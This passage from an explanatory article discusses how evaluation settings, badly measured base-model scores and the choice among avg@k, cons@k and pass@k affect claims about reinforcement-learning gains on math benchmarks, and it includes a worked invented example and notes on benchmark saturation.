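- The token limit. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe running Claude Opus 4.6 for their evaluation platform MathArena. It came close to a perfect score on AIME 2026 but did poorly on harder problems, where it often ran out of tokens. An outdated setting, which the software warned against using, fixed this.
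- The prompt. The phrase "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early, and it sometimes failed easy problems while solving harder ones.
- The answer parser. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in the required box, so MathArena now asks models to restate any answer it cannot read.
- The total compute. Vals AI has two entries for Grok 3 Mini Reasoning, probably at different effort settings. One scored 85.0% with about 16,600 tokens per problem, and the other 70.6% with about 5,900.

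The last condition is the hardest to check. TechCrunch quoted Nathan Lambert's complaint that nobody knew how much it had cost to get each model's best score. Two models sampled with the same k can also use different amounts of compute. On Vals AI's page, GPT 5.4 Mini used about three times as many tokens per problem as GPT 5.4, so 64 samples from Mini would use about three times as many tokens but cost about the same at the listed prices. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the reader cares about tokens, money or time.

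Giving both models identical settings can also be unfair. MathArena once allowed every model 20 tool calls on Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming puzzles. That was enough at first, but some newer open models kept hitting the limit. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. They now use the settings each developer recommends and try to reproduce the developer's own scores before publishing theirs.

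When comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, a sensible compromise is to give both versions the same token limit and number of samples, but let each use the prompt and temperature that suit it best. The researcher should choose the prompt and temperature using problems outside the test, because picking the best of several settings on the test itself raises the score by luck, and raises it more for whichever model was tested with more settings.

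### When the base model's score is too low

A gain from reinforcement learning is a difference between two scores, so a mistake that lowers the base model's score makes the gain look larger. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the base scores in seven widely shared papers with those in Qwen's official releases and in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-evaluation. Most of the papers reported base scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when properly evaluated.

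The likely causes are the wrong answer format, a weak parser, a temperature the developer does not recommend, a shorter output limit, and a prompt without worked examples. A researcher can fix any of these without training the model.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, attracted attention because even meaningless rewards seemed to improve math scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when rewarded for correct answers, 21.4 when rewarded at random and 16.4 when rewarded only for answer format. The paper reported a base score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Relative to 64.3%, the gains are about 14, 6 and 1 points.

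This correction may go too far, since a better prompt might have raised the trained models' scores too. Checking this requires running both versions with the same improved setup, so other researchers need access to the trained models. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish those models and every sampled answer with the paper. Surprising results of this kind also seem to depend on the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links the conflicting conclusions to how well the model already suits the task.

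A formatting problem affects the three metrics differently. Suppose a base model gets the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, but the parser can read only 70% of its answers, right or wrong. Its measured success rate is 42%. Now suppose training teaches it the format and nothing else:

| Score on this problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42% | 60% |
| Strict majority of all 64 samples | about 8% | about 93% |
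| pass@64 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A plurality vote over many samples that ignores unreadable answers would be right for both models. The average rises by 18 points while pass@64 stays the same, which is the pattern sharpening produces. The share of missing answers would show whether the gain came from sharpening or from fewer missing answers, but many papers don't report it.

### What each combination of changes suggests

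The table assumes that the conditions above match and that both models are evaluated with the same k. On a 30-problem benchmark, a change of one or two problems in cons@k or pass@k should usually count as flat.

| avg@k | cons@k | pass@k | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Flat or down | More reliable on problems the model could already solve | More samples finish, or use the right format | Compare the shares of missing answers; rescore the base model with its best prompt |
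| Up | Down | Any | Most gains came where a wrong answer still leads, and a few narrow leads disappeared | Wrong answers became more alike | Where the vote went from right to wrong, see whether correct samples fell or one wrong answer grew |
| Flat | Up | Any | Correct samples moved from safe problems to close ones | Wrong answers became more varied | Where the vote went from wrong to right, see whether correct samples rose or the top wrong answer shrank |
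| Up | Flat | Up | The model now sometimes solves problems it used to miss, but a wrong answer still wins there | More varied guessing | Read the correct solutions to the newly solved problems; draw fresh samples |
| Up | Up | Up | Broad improvement, including new problems | A badly scored base model, or test problems in the training data | Rescore the base model; test both on an exam newer than the training data |
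| Down | Flat or down | Up | Training made the answers more varied | The trained model ran at a higher temperature | Score both models at several temperatures |

Most of these checks need a table with one row per problem. For each model, the table should list the number of correct samples, the most common answer and its count, the most common wrong answer and its count, and the number of missing answers. Such data exist for some benchmarks. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page offers individual responses from 104 models on 1,734 problems.

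Without a table like that, the sizes of the changes still give some indication of where the gain came from. On a 30-problem exam, one correct sample out of 64 adds about 0.05 points to avg@64. Suppose pass@64 rises by three problems and avg@64 rises by 5 points. If the model solved each new problem only once, those three problems added about 0.15 points, and nearly all of the gain came from other problems. A paper that attributed the 5 points to new abilities would then be wrong.

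Epoch AI, a research institute, read the average and pass@k together in a 2025 analysis of competition problems by difficulty. On medium-hard problems, the models still made mistakes but solved each problem at least once in four samples, so they lacked reliability. They never solved any of the three hardest problems. The average alone would have shown only that the models could improve on both groups of problems.

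### A comparison from raw counts

This invented example compares a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, using 64 samples per problem from each model on 30 problems. Every sample gives a readable answer. To keep the table short, all problems in a group have the same counts.

| Problems in group | Base: correct samples | Base: top wrong answer | Trained: correct samples | Trained: top wrong answer | Vote before → after |
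|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 3 | 62 | 1 | Right → right |
| 6 | 36 | 9 | 52 | 5 | Right → right |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 40 | 15 | Right → right |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 40 | Right → wrong |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 36 | 18 | Wrong → right |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 45 | Wrong → wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 30 | Wrong → wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 50 | Wrong → wrong |

The base model has 826 correct samples out of 1,920 and the trained model has 1,176. The counts give these scores, with pass@8 from the unbiased estimator:

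| Metric | Base | Trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| avg@64 | 43.02% | 61.25% | +18.23 |
| cons@64, plurality | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| cons@64, strict majority | 46.7% | 73.3% | +26.7 |
| pass@8 | 80.6% | 84.6% | +4.1 |
| pass@64 | 90.0% | 86.7% | −3.3 |

An abstract based on this table could report a gain of 18 points, no gain, or a loss of coverage. If the writer used the strict-majority rule without mentioning it, the abstract could report a gain of almost 27 points in "majority accuracy".

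The gain in the average is real. Comparing the models problem by problem gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the gain is seven times that. Three quarters of the gain comes from the 19 problems in the first three groups, which the base model already got right by majority vote and the trained model solves more often. The trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who asks each question once.

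The plurality score is unchanged because six changes cancel out. On three problems, the correct answer overtook a wrong one. On three others, the correct answer lost the vote even though its count rose from 14 to 18, because a single wrong answer grew from 9 votes to 40. This is the rival explanation in the second row of the table of patterns, and a reader could not have detected it from the totals alone.

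When a strong model gives the same "wrong" answer 40 times out of 64, the official answer is also worth checking. Dekoninck and colleagues collected Apex, a set of problems that the best models of August 2025 could not solve. At a late stage, they checked their 24 candidates more closely and found that half had flaws that made them unsolvable.

The base model's plurality score is also less reliable than it looks. On eight of the problems it got right by voting, the correct answer led by only five or six votes, and a fresh set of 64 samples would probably reverse at least one result. The trained model gave the correct answer in more than half of its samples on all 22 problems it got right by voting. A user could therefore vote with far fewer samples and still expect to get most of those problems right. Training helps people who use voting mainly by reducing the number of samples they need.

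We can't draw a conclusion about coverage from pass@64. The base model solved two problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the base model missed. If both models had the same success rate on a problem, and two of their combined 128 samples were correct, both correct samples would come from the base model about a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on both problems is about one in 16.

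The evidence for the new problem is somewhat stronger, because if the two models were equally likely to solve it, all six correct samples would come from the trained model only about one time in 72. Pass@64 gives this problem the same weight as either of the others, since it depends only on whether at least one sample was correct. The sensible next step is to draw several hundred more samples on these three problems and read the correct solutions in case some were lucky guesses.

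### What happens near 100%

When a model averages 97%, its pass@k on the same samples must be between 97% and 100%, and its cons@k must be at least 94%. On a 30-problem exam, any two of the metrics therefore differ by less than two problems. A majority vote over many samples can still distinguish scattered errors from concentrated ones, but at an average of 96.7% the gap in cons@k is only one problem, far too little to show a real difference between two models.

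Pass@k reaches its ceiling first because it is never below the other two. The base model in the example averages only 43%, but its pass@64 is already 90%, so the trained model could have gained at most three problems. Cons@k usually reaches its ceiling next. A comparison that scores each problem as solved or unsolved needs at least six wins, even with no losses, to be significant at the 5% level. If the base model already solves 25 of 30 problems, even a perfect model can't show a significant gain. A researcher testing for wider coverage therefore needs a benchmark on which the base model's pass@k is low, whatever its average.

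For the strongest models, AIME is now well past this point. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. When Vals last updated the page, in April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, and the top 11 models were within 2.5 points of each other, or 12 answers out of 480. On MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT.

Scores on harder tests have also risen quickly. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, an AFP report from July 2026, says that systems from two Chinese companies each scored 100% on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of expert-written research-level problems, compared with 83.0% for the company's previous model. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, which makes small gaps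 between models harder to interpret. Even on Apex, the best score on the 12 problems is now 80%, and on a companion set of 48 slightly easier problems it is 94%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Benchmarks that experts compiled took longer to saturate, but keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help.

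AIME is still useful for smaller models. Most of the reinforcement-learning experiments on pass@k use models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models often average far below 70% on AIME, so all three metrics can still improve. Dekoninck and colleagues also see AIME's remaining value in testing small models and new training methods.

To compare the strongest models, they now take questions from recent mathematics papers. ArXivMath asks for a final answer, and ArXivLean asks for a formal proof in Lean. The latest scores are far apart:

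| Model | ArXivMath, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 17.0% |

Not every metric works on these newer tests. All three are possible on ArXivMath because its problems have final answers, but computing cons@k requires checking whether different-looking formulas are equal. AIME avoids this problem because its answers are whole numbers. MathArena's language-model judge compares each answer with the official one, but a majority vote would require comparing the answers with each other.

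On ArXivLean, as with Lean proofs in general, voting makes little sense and pass@k is the realistic score.

Pass@k also suits problems that no human has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of these open problems for which a program can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with up to a million tokens per run, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the program accepts. Pass@4 is the natural score because one success in four runs is enough to settle a problem, and the three failures hardly matter.

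Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer are now obsolete for testing the strongest models. It recommends giving up at least one of those features. Without easy grading, benchmark designers lose the simple count of correct samples that avg@k, cons@k and pass@k all start from.
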